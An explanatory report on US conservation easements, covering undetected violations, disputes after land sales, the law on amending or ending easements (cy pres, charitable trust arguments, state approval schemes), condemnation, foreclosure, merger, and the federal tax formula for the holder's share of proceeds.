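Some breaches stay hidden for decades. About 53% of the insurer's refusals in the 2024 briefing concerned boundary problems and trespassers, and a fifth of those problems were more than twenty years old. In many cases the trust had not noticed the problem despite evidence in its own files.

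### Why the missing breaches matter

Schuster and Arcese modelled how the rate of disputes affects what easements achieve. They compared easements with buying the same land to protect bird habitat in south-western British Columbia over 100 years. Buying the land cost about 457 million Canadian dollars, compared with 162 million for easements if nobody ever broke them.

The researchers had no local data on disputes, so they tried several rates. In some simulated disputes, the holder paid to stop the owner in time. In others, the damage had already happened and the habitat lost part of its value. With disputes on 0.28% of easements a year, the network lost 3.7% of its biodiversity value over the century and cost 180 million dollars. With disputes on 2.8% a year, it lost nearly a third and cost 355 million, which made easements hardly better value than purchase. The researchers assumed how much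 habitat was lost in each dispute, so the results are more useful for showing which factors matter than as a forecast.

Serious claims to the insurer Terrafirma in 2022 came to 0.14% of the parcels it insured. Aaron Welch, the head of Colorado's Division of Conservation, told The Colorado Sun (2025) that violations occur on roughly 1% of the properties it monitors each year. His office tracks nearly 800 easements, so this would mean about eight violations a year. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one counts serious claims and the other counts violations. Welch also declined to release the data behind his figure, citing confidentiality rules. But an easement programme with serious damage on 1% of its land each year would do much worse over time than one with serious damage on 0.14%.

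### Checks from outside the land trusts

Public records and satellite images could reveal breaches that trusts miss, but the available studies are about somewhat different questions. *Unpacking conservation easements' assessed land use designations* (Dyckman, McMahan and colleagues, 2024) examined how tax assessors classified land under easement in 12 counties across six states from 1997 to 2008 or 2009. Assessors classified most of the parcels as residential or agricultural, and the residential share grew over time.

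The number of parcels classified as residential can increase even if every owner obeys the deed. An assessor's classification describes the use for which the county taxes a parcel, and it can stay the same even when the easement forbids that use. Many easements also permit a house or two.

Satellite data offer a more direct view of the ground.

*Conservation easements target high quality lands but do not increase their quality* (2025) used yearly maps of land cover and moist habitat in part of the western United States to compare land under easement with other private land. It found that easements went to land that was already in better condition and did not improve it further. Most easements forbid harm but do not require improvement, so this result is not a sign of widespread violation. It also does not rule out violations, because one illegal house on a large ranch would barely change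 the ranch's average condition.

Counting violations directly would require comparing each new building or clearing with the deed's terms and any approval the trust had given. Rissman and Butsic called for research on the violations that trusts do not pursue. For now, the public does some of this checking. The Land Trust Accreditation Commission is receiving more comments about accredited trusts, and most of the substantive ones concern enforcement or an apparent lack of it.

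### The moment of sale

Later owners are a major source of disputes in all three sets of figures, but their share varies. They accounted for all 19 lawsuits against owners in Danskin's survey and 147 of the 190 covered insurance claims that involved owners (77%). The share fell although more land had changed hands, which may mean that original owners have become more willing to fight, or only that insurance claims include smaller disputes than lawsuits do. None of these sources gives the number of easements on land that now belongs to later owners, so nobody can calculate from them how much a sale raises the risk for a particular property.

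*Managing Landowner Succession on Conservation Easements* (Kazer, Rissman and colleagues, 2022) helps explain why a sale causes difficulty, drawing on interviews with 18 successor landowners, 14 staff of easement holders and 12 other experts. Some buyers do not know that the land has an easement, or do not understand its terms and what compliance will cost. A recorded easement binds them anyway, but those who learn of it late may doubt its legitimacy and look for a way out. Others know about the easement and ignore it. Many holders have too few staff to police every property closely and depend on owners to comply voluntarily.

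The holder may not know about the sale either. A public district in Sonoma County, California, holds about 300 easements, and owners must tell it when they sell. According to the Sonoma County Civil Grand Jury's *A Review of Sonoma County Agricultural Preservation and Open Space District*, some owners don't do so in time, and the county recorder doesn't automatically notify the district. Kazer and colleagues recommend that holders ask owners about their plans at each visit and set up alerts for property sales. The federal conservation agency's Wisconsin office visits each property only once every five years, so it runs frequent title searches.

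Even a carefully chosen buyer may challenge an easement. Rissman and Butsic describe a 2,000-acre ranch whose owners granted an easement and then sold the land to a "conservation buyer" whom the land trust and its funders had approved. A few years later, the buyer asked for a new road to serve a housing development next door. The trust refused, and the buyer lobbied its board members one by one before selling the ranch. The next owner asked to enlarge a house considerably and, when the trust refused, asked to transfer the easement to a different holder. The trust refused again, and a year later the owner returned with plans for a smaller house that appeared to comply. The trust had kept the restriction in place through two sales, but it had spent $15,000 and its staff and board had come under considerable pressure.

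In Larkspur, Colorado, a land trust called the Douglas Land Conservancy failed at the same point. A property under an easement that protected views near Greenland Ranch changed owners in 2022, just as the trust's executive director was retiring. The new director approved a different site for the house without amending the easement or telling Great Outdoors Colorado, the state agency that had helped to pay for it. The owner began to build a two-storey house on a ridge, although the original terms called for a one-storey house hidden from view. The agency learned of this only after construction was well under way. It let the house stay but required the owner to screen it with trees, accept a smaller building area, and give up the rights to create a lake and build a boathouse and dock.

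The buyer in that case had asked for and received permission, so the usual process for catching a violation never started. Land trusts often change leaders. About 30% of trusts that applied to renew their accreditation between 2021 and 2024 had replaced at least one executive director within five years. The people who understand an easement can therefore leave on both sides at once, and their successors have to learn what it means from the written record.

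## Can the owner and the land trust agree to change or end an easement?

Suppose the buyer who wants to put ten houses on the farm offers the land trust $500,000 to sign a deed releasing the fields from the easement. The trust could use the money to protect a larger farm elsewhere. Ordinary property law allows such deals. As McLaughlin and Weeks (2009) explain in *In Defense of Conservation Easements*, the holder of an ordinary easement can release it alone or agree with the landowner to change its terms. For example, someone with a right of way across a neighbour's field can give it up, because the right exists for that person's benefit.

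A conservation easement is supposed to benefit the public, and taxpayers have often helped to pay for it. Yet Section 2 of the Uniform Conservation Easement Act lets the parties release, modify or terminate one "in the same manner as other easements". Under that rule on its own, a perpetual easement would last only as long as its holder wanted to keep it. The farmer's easement is therefore permanent only if something can stop the trust from accepting the offer.

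### Limits in the deed

The deed may specify which changes the parties can make. Some deeds allow amendments that serve the easement's purpose, while others do not mention amendment. Many deeds written to qualify for the federal tax deduction let only a court end the easement.

An Illinois case, Bjork v. Draper, shows how a court may read an amendment clause. *When Perpetual Is Not Forever* (Jay, 2012) describes how the Drapers bought a historic house under an easement that kept it open to public view. The holder, the Lake Forest Open Lands Association, agreed to amend the easement to let the Drapers build an addition and a new driveway. In return, they would protect an equal area elsewhere on the property, remove modern features such as aluminium siding, and follow a landscaping plan meant to reopen the view. Their neighbours, the Bjorks, lived within 500 feet, which was close enough to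 sue under Illinois law.

The appellate court held in 2008 that the parties could amend a perpetual easement. The deed had an amendment clause, and the court read "perpetual" as describing the conservation values, not the exact wording of the document. But the court objected to amendments that contradicted the deed's ban on new improvements to the land. After a second trial, the Drapers had to remove a driveway turnaround and the trees that blocked the view. They kept the addition, which did not affect the public's view and would have been hard to remove.

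Jay criticises the court's focus on contradictions. Most useful amendments change some existing term, so a strict version of this test would leave little use for the amendment clause. She would rather ask how an amendment affects the land's conservation values, whether it is consistent with the donor's intent, and whether it improperly benefits a private person.

### The ban on private benefit

Federal tax law forbids charities such as land trusts from using their assets to enrich private people. A trust might break this rule by giving an owner back the right to build, swapping protected land for less valuable land, or releasing an easement for nothing. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can then revoke the trust's tax exemption. If an insider benefits, such as a director of the trust, the IRS can instead tax that person 25% of the excess benefit, and a further 200% if they do not correct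 it in time.

The threat of losing its tax exemption limits a trust less than it seems to. Jay finds it hard to imagine a trust losing its exemption over one poor decision, because the test looks at the organisation's work as a whole. The rule also mainly restricts the price. If releasing the farmer's fields is worth $500,000 to the buyer, the trust may not do it for $5,000, but the rule doesn't prevent a sale at full value, because the buyer gets nothing for free. McLaughlin and Weeks warn that if this were the only limit, trusts could sell easements whenever they wanted money for other projects, or even their own running costs.

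### States that require outside approval

Some states do not leave the decision to the two parties. Jay compared several of them in 2012.

In Massachusetts, a holder could release land from an easement only after a public hearing and with official approval. The officials had to consider the public interest in conserving the land and any public plans for developing it. Restrictions that protected farmland were harder to remove, because either the land had to be no longer suitable for farming or two-thirds of each house of the legislature had to vote for release.

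Maine's 2007 reform required a court to approve any termination of an easement, and any amendment that would materially detract from its purposes, in a case that included the attorney general. If the change made the land more valuable, the court calculated the increase and directed that sum to the holder or another body to spend on protecting other land. An owner would therefore have had little financial reason to seek a release.

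New Hampshire's attorney general worked with leading land trusts to write guidelines based on existing charity law. The office looked more closely at riskier amendments and took part in the court proceedings needed to end an easement. This kept the cost of minor corrections low, but it required an office with enough staff to review amendments. A national committee drafting a model law on charitable assets noted that other states might not be able to afford the same oversight.

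A public hearing makes a secret deal difficult, but it may not stop a popular one, such as a plan to replace a protected field with cheap housing. A judge is less exposed to local pressure but needs someone to argue against the change.

### How cy pres works

In states without such a statute, the main candidate for an outside check is cy pres, a court's power to redirect a charitable gift whose purpose has failed. The court first decides whether the purpose has become impossible or impracticable. It then asks whether the donor had a broader charitable aim or cared only about the particular use named in the gift. If the aim was broader, the court chooses a new use as close as possible to the original. *Amending Perpetual Conservation Easements* (McLaughlin 2006) cites an 1867 Massachusetts case about a trust set up to promote the abolition of slavery. The Thirteenth Amendment had since abolished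 slavery, so the court directed the money towards helping former slaves.

McLaughlin's earlier article, *Rethinking the Perpetual Nature of Conservation Easements* (2005), describes an easement donation as a bargain with the public. The donor may control the land after death only while the restriction provides enough public benefit to justify enforcing it. If the easement's purpose fails, a court could give it a new conservation purpose, especially if the donor was strongly attached to that piece of land. Otherwise, the court could end the easement and use the easement's share of the sale price to pursue the old purpose elsewhere.

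The buyer's $500,000 offer would fail this test because the farm can still be farmed. A high offer from someone who wants to build on the land does not make the easement's purpose impracticable.

Courts also have a more flexible power, called administrative deviation, to change how a charity carries out a gift without changing the gift's purpose. A court used it to let trustees sell the Pulitzer family's newspaper shares after the paper became unprofitable. With an easement, a court might use it to change an outdated farming rule that was making the farm harder to run.

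### A good amendment and a bad one

Most requests are less drastic than releasing a whole farm. In 2007, the Land Trust Alliance published principles for handling them, which it had asked a group of experts to write. Under these principles, an amendment should serve the public interest, fit the trust's mission and comply with the law. It should not endanger the trust's charitable status or give anyone an improper private benefit. It should be consistent with the easement's purpose and with the documented intentions of the donor and any direct funder. Its net effect on the conservation values the easement protects must be positive or neutral.

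An owner who gives up more rights can usually meet these conditions. In Strasburg v. Commissioner (2000), a landowner had given an easement to the Montana Land Reliance and later amended it to add limits. The US Tax Court valued the original easement at $800,000 and the amendment at another $290,000. The case was mainly about those values, but Jay reads it as showing that an amendment can count as a new charitable gift.

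The case of Myrtle Grove, a 160-acre historic plantation on Maryland's Eastern Shore, is a clear example of a failed amendment. Its owner, Margaret Donoho, deeply resented her brother's sale of the neighbouring family land for five-acre house lots. In 1975 she gave an easement over her own share to the National Trust for Historic Preservation, a charity. The deed had no amendment clause and prohibited subdivision, except for one lot on which a descendant could build a house.

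After Donoho died, her heirs agreed to sell the property for $3 million to a family trust that Herbert Miller, a Washington developer, had set up for his wife's benefit. They first asked the National Trust for written confirmation that the restrictions would bind every future owner. An official replied that easement restrictions "never 'dissolve' over time". The Millers said they spent more than $2.5 million on improvements, and they won architectural awards for the restoration. They then tried to sell the estate and an adjoining wood lot for $6.5 million, and later for $5.5 million. When no buyer came forward, their estate agent suggested dividing the estate.

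In February 1994 the National Trust approved this idea in principle. Under the terms in its letter, the full original restrictions would have remained on only 47 acres around the historic buildings. The property, which was two lots by then, would have become seven, each with its own house and room for extras such as a pool or tennis court. In exchange, the National Trust would have received $68,700, control over the design of houses on three of the lots, and a protected strip of trees along the entrance drive. The Millers argued that selling lots would help pay for the estate's upkeep.

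The plan violates the later principles in at least two ways. It would have allowed the kind of subdivision that Donoho gave the easement to prevent, and the strip of trees could not make up for new houses on open land. McLaughlin finds the case troubling because the National Trust meant well. The Trust had dealt with the owners for years, received a plausible request for help with upkeep, and negotiated something in return for each concession.

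After public opposition, the National Trust withdrew its approval within months, and the owner sued for breach of contract. Maryland's attorney general also went to court to defend the easement. The attorney general and the National Trust argued that it was a charitable trust, which the parties could not change in this way without a cy pres ruling. The dispute ended in a settlement. According to the Land Trust Alliance's *Attorney General for the State of Maryland v. Patrice R. Miller* (2020), the consent judgment forbids the parties to act against the easement's terms, or to amend, release or extinguish it without the attorney general's consent. The easement stayed on the land, but the settlement set no precedent on whether the easement was a charitable trust.

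### Is a donated easement a charitable trust?

McLaughlin and Weeks argue that an easement is a charitable trust or the equivalent. They compare two kinds of gift. Someone who writes a $50 cheque to a charity lets it spend the money on any part of its work. Someone who gives money for a scholarship fund creates a trust, and the charity must use the money for scholarships. Donating an easement looks much more like the scholarship gift, because the donor names a particular piece of land, sets out detailed restrictions and usually says that they will last for ever.

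This can be so even if the deed doesn't contain the word "trust". Courts have long applied trust rules to gifts of land for a stated purpose. In 1960, for example, Massachusetts's highest court held that the state had to use donated land around Walden Pond to preserve "the Walden of Emerson and Thoreau". On this view, the land trust that holds the farmer's easement may agree to amendments that serve the easement's purpose, if it has the power to amend, but must go to court before allowing houses on the fields.

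The Restatement (Third) of Property, an influential summary of American property law written by judges, lawyers and professors, supports a similar approach. Under section 7.11, changed conditions can justify modifying or ending a conservation easement in only two cases. If its particular purpose becomes impracticable, a court can use cy pres to substitute another conservation purpose. If the easement can no longer serve any conservation purpose, a court may end it, with payment of damages. According to the drafters' comments, changed conditions cannot justify more development on the land.

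Jay objects that this section describes what its drafters wanted the law to be. Few courts had ruled on the subject, so there was little law to restate, and the drafters borrowed a rule about trusts instead of adapting existing property rules. A Restatement does not bind courts. The wording also leaves unclear whether the owner and the holder may choose a new conservation purpose themselves, although Jay thinks the reference to cy pres probably implies that a court must be involved.

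Jay's strongest argument comes from the state statutes. About half of them draw on the Uniform Act, which allows the parties to end a conservation easement in the same way as any other easement. The drafters addressed charitable trusts only in their comments, even in the 2007 revision. Burnett, who served on the drafting committee, wrote in 1981 that he thought the committee wanted to take no position on whether states should apply cy pres. Jay asks what the statute would do beyond making easements valid if trust law controls every important decision about them.

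One answer is that the Act was mainly meant to make conservation easements valid. Its drafters said they left out trust law partly because states do not usually put it in their property codes. In their comments, they noted that a holder may need a court's approval even though the Act treats its easement like any other. The two rules can work together because property law governs whether a signed release is enough to transfer the right, while charity law governs whether the trust was allowed to sign it. Similarly, a charity's treasurer can write a valid cheque on the scholarship fund but is not allowed to spend that money on repairing the office roof.

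Cy pres could also be unfair to the landowner. Suppose farming becomes impracticable on the farmer's land, and a court changes the easement's purpose from farming to wildlife habitat. The new purpose might need stricter limits, and a later owner who bought the land under the farming restriction could lose much of its remaining value. Jay prefers that courts modify an easement so it can still serve its original purpose, and that they weigh the public's interest and investment before allowing any change.

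C. Timothy Lindstrom went further in a 2008 article on the Wyoming dispute described below, arguing that land trusts and public bodies may change or end their easements as they see fit, if the landowner agrees and they follow federal tax law. He also distrusted attorneys general as guardians of easements, because a future one might not support conservation. McLaughlin and Weeks reply that his approach ignores the purpose for which people gave the easements. Donoho, for instance, gave hers after a National Trust representative told her that her land would be "forever protected". Lindstrom's worry about hostile officials is reasonable, but under cy pres an attorney general cannot end an easement alone, because a judge must find that its purpose has failed.

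Jay wants each state to enact a proper process for all terminations and some amendments, and she does not defend private releases of this kind. She also notes that her preferred test and cy pres would often lead to the same result. She and McLaughlin disagree mainly about states that have not enacted such a process. In those states, Jay would hold the parties only to the statute and the deed, while McLaughlin would also require them to go to court.

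The few court decisions do not settle the matter. In 2006 a Tennessee judge let a road cross land under an easement in return for substitute land, using reasoning close to section 7.11. But a Maryland appeals court in 2011, and the US Tax Court in a 2012 case about Colorado easements, declined to apply charitable trust rules to the easements before them. McLaughlin and Weeks's argument also applies only to easements that owners donated at least in part, not to those that a holder bought at full price or that a county required in return for a building permit.

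### Wyoming: the county that gave an easement back

A duty to go to court is of little use if nobody can enforce it. In 1993 the owners of the Meadowood Ranch gave Johnson County, Wyoming, an easement over its roughly 1,043 acres, along with one acre of the land itself. The easement was to last forever unless "unforeseeable circumstances" made it impossible to continue. The county commissioners set up a Scenic Preserve Trust to hold such gifts, with themselves as trustees.

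Fred and Linda Dowd bought the ranch in 1999. Two years later, a company that owned minerals under the land was considering drilling for methane, which the easement prohibited but the Dowds could not prevent. They asked the county to end the easement. In August 2002 the commissioners signed a deed that gave the Dowds both the acre and the easement, and declared the easement "extinguished and terminated". The easement had reduced the ranch's value by an estimated $1 million or more, and the county apparently received no payment for giving it up.

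Robert Hicks, a county resident who owned the local newspaper, sued. He argued that the commissioners needed a court's permission and that the easement's purpose had not become impossible. As *Could Coalbed Methane Be the Death of Conservation Easements?* recounts, he pointed out that the drilling structures affected only 0.1% of the ranch.

No court ruled on that argument. In *Hicks v. Dowd* (2007), the Wyoming Supreme Court held that Hicks had no standing. Under Wyoming law, only the person who set up a charitable trust, the attorney general or a "qualified beneficiary" with a special interest could enforce it, and Hicks would benefit only as any member of the public would. One reason for this rule is that anyone who disagreed with a charity's decisions could otherwise sue it. The court accepted that the Scenic Preserve Trust was a charitable trust, but only because neither side disputed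 it. The decision therefore offers little guidance about an ordinary land trust whose deed never mentions a trust.

The attorney general had declined to join the case in 2004 because he believed the lawyers already involved represented the public's interests. The Wyoming Supreme Court noted that he could now reconsider. In 2008 he filed his own suit, Salzburg v. Dowd, which the parties settled in 2010. A judge declared the county's deed void and restored the easement. The easement was amended to acknowledge that the Dowds did not control the drilling and to allow another holder to take over. The judge did not say why the attorney general could sue or whether trust law applied.

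The public got its easement back nearly eight years after the county gave it away. This happened because a newspaper owner spent years on a case he lost, and an attorney general then changed position.

### Colorado: a court order with nobody opposed

Even when a case goes to court, there may be no one arguing for the easement. In Otero County, Colorado, the Walter family gave easements to the local land trust, hoping to earn state tax credits they could sell. New appraisals showed the original values were far too high, so the credits would be worth very little. In 2005 the family and the land trust jointly asked a judge to end the easements.

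The deeds allowed this only if conditions "on or surrounding the Property" changed so much that conservation became impossible. Nothing had happened to the land, and the petition instead cited conditions surrounding "the grant" of the easements, which probably meant the disappointing tax credits. The two sides attached a proposed order, and the judge signed it. According to Jay, Colorado's conservation community did not learn of the case until it was over.

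A court hearing may not be a sufficient safeguard, because a judge who hears only from two parties that want the same result may have no reason to notice that they have changed a crucial phrase. Maine's statute addresses this by requiring the attorney general to take part.

### When a neighbour can sue

Another private landowner may have a better claim than a member of the public. The Land Trust Alliance's *MST, LLC v. North American Land Trust* (2022) summarises a case in which a company, MST, owned one part of a property under an easement and challenged an amendment that removed the restrictions from 57 acres in another part. The court held that MST had standing because the same easement covered its land.

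The case still did not save the easement on those 57 acres. A neighbour who can sue can also settle on terms that suit the neighbour, and in September 2025 the court approved a settlement in which the parties agreed that the amendment was valid. A hospital involved in the dispute paid undisclosed sums to MST and the land trust, and the hospital and MST agreed on a private covenant restricting the 57 acres. The covenant's terms are not public, but two landowners may be able to drop a covenant between them whenever they both wish. The consent judgment at Myrtle Grove, by contrast, gave the attorney general a veto over future changes.

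Neighbours in Boulder County, Colorado, had less success. The Colorado Court of Appeals' *Keep Airport v. BOCC Boulder* (2026) concerns an easement that the county obtained in 1982 when it approved a small subdivision called Kanemoto Estates. The easement kept one parcel as farmland, but it was weaker than the farmer's from the start because the deed let the county end the restriction if officials found that a proposed development fitted the county's current plan and land-use rules.

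In 2023 the owner asked the county to end the easement so that the nearby city of Longmont could annex the land for housing. After public hearings, the planning commission agreed unanimously. The county commissioners then voted two to one to end the easement, with conditions meant to ensure lower-cost homes (BizWest, 2024). The developer planned up to 426 homes on the 40-acre site.

The neighbours sued under the name Keep Airport Road Environmental and Safe. The trial judge let them bring the case but ruled that the county had acted properly, according to BizWest's *Judge rejects neighbors' complaint in conservation easement case* (2024). In January 2026 the Colorado Court of Appeals held that they had no right to sue, because they had not signed the easement and nothing in its wording showed that the parties meant to benefit them directly. Colorado's statute lets only the person who granted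 the easement or its holder sue to protect it. The court also noted that the law in force in 1982 allowed the parties to end an easement by agreement.

The neighbours would probably have had standing in Illinois if their land lay within 500 feet. The court also mentioned a Tennessee case in which any resident of the state could enforce an easement, because the statute said that holders kept easements for the benefit of the people.

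The neighbours argued that Colorado courts already let people challenge a rezoning next door that harms their property. The judges replied that ending the easement was not that kind of land-use decision, because it did not permit any building and only removed an obstacle to a later permit. The neighbours may therefore have another chance to object when the developer seeks approval for the houses, but by then the easement will no longer forbid building them.

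## What else can end an easement, and who gets the money?

The farmer's easement can end even if the owner and the land trust both want to keep it. A pipeline company may take part of the farm, a bank may foreclose on it, or the easement may lapse because nobody renewed an old record. Some of these events produce money, and federal tax law is meant to secure a share for the land trust.

### Compulsory purchase

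A government may take private land for public use if it pays for the land. Americans call this power eminent domain and its use condemnation. Legislatures often extend the power to pipeline and electricity companies. A perpetual easement doesn't protect land from condemnation, because the easement is itself property that the government can take.

The University of Georgia School of Law Land Conservation Clinic's *Condemnation FAQ for Georgia Land Trusts* (2025) describes how condemnation works in that state. The agency must first try to buy the land by agreement. If that fails, the agency and the owner usually each choose an assessor, those two choose a third, and a majority of the three sets the price. Either side can then ask a jury to reconsider the amount. A land trust can object that the agency lacks the power to condemn, that the project is not a public use or that the agency skipped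 a required step, but if those objections fail, only the price remains in dispute.

The price an agency must pay for conserved land affects where it builds. Suppose a farm is worth $1,000,000 without an easement and $600,000 with one. An agency that pays the owner $600,000 and the trust nothing gets the farm for 40% less than an identical unrestricted farm next door, which gives it a reason to route a road through conserved land. The Georgia guide argues that the agency must pay the trust too, since state law treats the easement as an interest in land and Georgia courts already require payment for ordinary easements. The trust has no claim if the easement already permits the project.

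A Virginia pipeline case shows how the money is divided. In 1996 a landowner gave The Nature Conservancy, a national conservation charity, an easement over 900 acres in Roanoke County. Mountain Valley Pipeline later condemned permanent rights over 8 of those acres and temporary rights over 16, and in 2018 a court let it take possession immediately. The charity and the current owner, Mark Cronk, then had to split the payment. The deed tied the charity's share to the easement's value at the time of the gift (Levin, 2021, *Mountain Valley Pipeline LLC v. 23.74 Acres of Land*). A 1996 appraisal had valued the land at $930,800 without the easement and $105,000 with it, so the easement accounted for $825,800, or 88.72% of the land's unrestricted value.

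Cronk accepted that figure for the 8 acres but not for the other 16. The deed gave the charity a share when a taking "abrogated" the restrictions, and he argued that temporary construction only harmed them. The court agreed that "abrogated" meant destroying a right, not just harming it, but had too little evidence to say which had happened. Levin suggests that new deeds cover temporary takings explicitly.

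In April 2026 Virginia made such takings more expensive. Under the Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 980* (2026), anyone who condemns land under an easement must also repay the state for the landowner's conservation tax credits and the local government for the property tax the owner avoided, in proportion to the land taken. The state and the local government must spend the money in line with the easement's conservation purposes. Utilities can still take conserved land, but the law removes some of the discount on it.

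#### Land already in public use

A holder may also argue that the land already serves the public. Under the doctrine of prior public use, a body with a general power to condemn may not take property already in public use for a different public use unless the legislature has clearly allowed it.

Columbia Gas faced this argument when it sought a pipeline route across a 231-acre farm in Marysville, Ohio. The state's agriculture department had held an easement over the farm since 2003 (Ohio Court of Appeals, 2023). The court held that the doctrine applied and told the trial judge to decide whether the pipeline would destroy the land's agricultural use (Land Trust Alliance, *Columbia Gas of Ohio, Inc. v. Bailey*, 2023). That test may not help much against a buried pipe if the owner can farm above it once the trench is filled.

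The largest current dispute is in Maryland, over a power line, the Maryland Piedmont Reliability Project. Its developer, PSEG Renewable Transmission, asked the state for permission to build it in December 2024 and warned of blackouts as data centres in Northern Virginia use more electricity. An opponent of the line told The Daily Record (2026) that more than 400 properties lie in its path. Scotten (2025) reported in *As AI drives up electricity demand, rural residents get caught* that the route could cross thousands of acres of protected land.

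PSEG has not yet taken any of this land, because it cannot condemn property until state regulators approve the line. The lawsuits so far concern surveys. A federal judge ordered landowners to admit PSEG's surveyors in three cases, and the company filed a fourth in February 2026. That case included 33 tracts on which Carroll County holds 45 easements and similar restrictions. Carroll County (2026) replied that the state's survey law covers only "private land", that the county's easements are public property, and that Maryland's condemnation law does not clearly allow a company to take them. It contrasted this with North Carolina, where a statute expressly authorises condemning conservation easements. A private land trust could not argue that its easements are public property, so a public holder may be safer on this point.

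After the landowners' own challenge failed, they asked the US Supreme Court in November 2026 to hear it (Willis, 2026, *Opponents of controversial Maryland power line ask Supreme Court*). They object that a private company may enter their land before the state has approved its project (Focal News, 2026, *Maryland Landowners Ask Supreme Court to Block Power Line Surveys*). A win would delay the surveys but would not protect the easements from condemnation later. The Maryland General Assembly's *Senate Bill 955* proposed to protect them by forbidding anyone to condemn land under a conservation easement for an overhead transmission line.

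### Mortgages and unpaid taxes

A mortgage recorded before the easement outranks it. Suppose the farmer borrowed $300,000 against the farm, then granted the easement, and later stopped repaying the loan. The bank could force a sale and be paid first from the proceeds, and the buyer would normally get the farm without the easement.

The usual defence against foreclosure is a subordination agreement, in which the lender accepts that its mortgage ranks behind the easement. If the lender then forecloses, the farm is sold with the restriction still on it. A trust that failed to get this agreement can try to pay the missed instalments or buy the farm at the sale, but either could cost far more than the easement did.

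A donor can deduct an easement on mortgaged land only if the lender has subordinated its mortgage to the easement by the time of the gift. Ramona Mitchell, a Colorado landowner, lost her deduction because she gave an easement in 2003 and her mortgage lender did not subordinate until 2005. She argued that a default had been very unlikely, but the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit held in 2015 that this made no difference.

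A lender may subordinate its mortgage to an easement and still keep a claim to the money. In Kaufman v. Shulman, a Boston couple gave an easement over the front of their historic house. Their bank agreed to rank behind it but kept first claim on insurance and condemnation payments, an arrangement the law firm Hunton describes as standard practice. The IRS argued that the holder might then never receive its share. In 2012 the First Circuit rejected this argument because the owners had promised the holder its share and could not be expected to bind every other creditor. The court noted that a city collecting unpaid taxes would also be paid before the holder, so the IRS's reading would have ruled out almost every donated easement.

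Unpaid property taxes can also end an easement. A tax debt usually outranks other claims on the land, even older ones, and in some states the buyer at a tax sale takes the land free of those claims. In Florida, a statute lets conservation easements survive tax sales. Elsewhere, the trust may have to pay the overdue taxes and recover the money from the owner, which it can do only if it learns of the sale in time. The US Supreme Court held in 1983 that a county must notify a mortgage lender named in the public records before selling the land for taxes. The same reasoning should protect an easement holder, but checking the tax records at each yearly visit costs less than suing over missing notice.

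### Merger, old records and long silence

Some easements can end without anyone meaning them to. Suppose the farmer's daughter leaves the farm in her will to the land trust that holds the easement. The trust now owns both, and under ordinary property law the easement disappears, because nobody needs an easement over their own land. Lawyers call this merger. If the trust later sold the farm without a new easement, the buyer could claim to have bought it unrestricted.

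One argument against merger is that the trust holds the easement for the public's benefit, so the two interests do not belong to the same owner. A cautious trust would not rely on a judge accepting this argument. Many deeds say the easement will survive if the holder acquires the land. The trust can also transfer the easement to another holder before it takes the farm, or record a new easement when it sells.

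#### Marketable title acts

About twenty states have marketable title acts, which spare buyers from searching the land records back to the beginning. Under a typical act, a buyer needs an unbroken chain of recorded ownership back to a deed at least forty years old, known as the root of title. Most interests older than that deed end unless a later document specifically mentions them or their owner has filed a notice to preserve them.

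Suppose the farmer's easement dates from 1980, and a 1982 deed transferring the farm does not mention it. In 2022 that deed becomes old enough to serve as the root of title, and the easement could lapse. A general phrase in later deeds, such as "subject to easements of record", may not preserve it. Many acts exempt easements that leave physical evidence on the land, but a ban on building does not qualify.

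Some states exempt conservation easements. In the others, the trust has to file its notice before the period runs out and file again every few decades. Filing is easy, but a small trust's staff may have changed many times before the next notice is due. Most easements are too new for this problem to have arisen.

#### Abandonment and acquiescence

The holder of an ordinary easement can abandon it only by showing an intention to give it up. Failing to use it is not enough. This test suits a right of way better than a conservation easement, which the trust never visibly uses. A more realistic danger is that a court accepts an owner's argument that the trust ignored a breach for too long. The restriction may then formally survive while that breach becomes permanent.

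In the 1980s, the owner of a house at Pebble Beach, California, got a building permit on condition that he protect the surrounding land as open space and restore its native plants. He put in a three-hole golf course instead. The California Coastal Commission, the state agency in charge, did nothing for about eighteen years, and by then a couple named Feduniak had bought the property. The trial judge held that it was too late to make them remove the course. The Court of Appeal reversed in 2007, finding that the public interest in protecting the coast outweighed the unfairness to the owners, who could have found the recorded restrictions.

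Courts are less willing to hold delay against a public agency than against a private litigant, so a land trust should not expect the same leniency. Many deeds include a clause stating that failure to enforce the easement once does not waive the right to enforce it later. These clauses help, but a dated letter objecting to a breach is better evidence that the trust never accepted it.

### A holder that closes

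When a land trust closes, its easements remain in the land records, but nobody may be left to visit the land or sue over violations. Easements in this position are often called orphaned easements. Charity law generally requires a dissolving charity to pass its assets to another charity, but a second trust that receives the farm's easement without the $25,000 monitoring endowment has to raise that money or neglect the monitoring. It may also be wary of taking on an easement with a vague deed, a missing baseline report or a house that the first trust should have stopped the owner from building.

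A court can appoint a new holder, and in some states the attorney general can enforce the easement in the meantime, but both depend on someone noticing that the easement needs a new holder. Until then the owner can build without objection, and after enough years the owner can argue acquiescence.

Naming a backup holder in the deed addresses part of this problem, and Virginia's statute provides one by default. The backup should also agree in advance to serve, and the monitoring fund should transfer with the easement.

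### The holder's share under federal tax law

An owner who wants a federal deduction must plan in the deed for the easement's end. Treasury Regulation 1.170A-14(g)(6), issued in 1986, sets the terms. Its main condition, as summarised in the Journal of Accountancy's *Eleventh Circuit judicial extinguishment proceeds formula invalid*, is that a court may extinguish the restriction if an unexpected change around the property makes conservation there impossible or impractical, and the holder must spend its share of the proceeds from any later sale on similar conservation purposes. McLaughlin's *Internal Revenue Code Section 170(h)* describes the aim as replacing, on the public's behalf, the conservation value the public lost.

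The requirement to end an easement through a court is strict. In Carpenter v. Commissioner (2012), the deed let the owners and the holder end the easement by written agreement. The Tax Court denied the deduction and rejected the owners' argument that the doctrine of cy pres would have required them to go to court anyway (Melchiorre, 2020, *IRS Lists Charitable Contribution Cases*).

The regulation's second paragraph sets the holder's share. It treats the easement as a property right worth a fixed proportion of the whole:

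holder's share = (value without the easement − value with it) ÷ value without it

Both values date from the day of the gift. If the farm was worth $1,000,000 without the easement and $600,000 with it, the holder's share is $400,000 ÷ $1,000,000, or 40%. That share stays the same however much prices change. If a court later extinguishes the easement and the land sells for $2,000,000, the holder receives 40% of the proceeds, or $800,000. The regulation makes an exception where state law gives the owner all of the proceeds.

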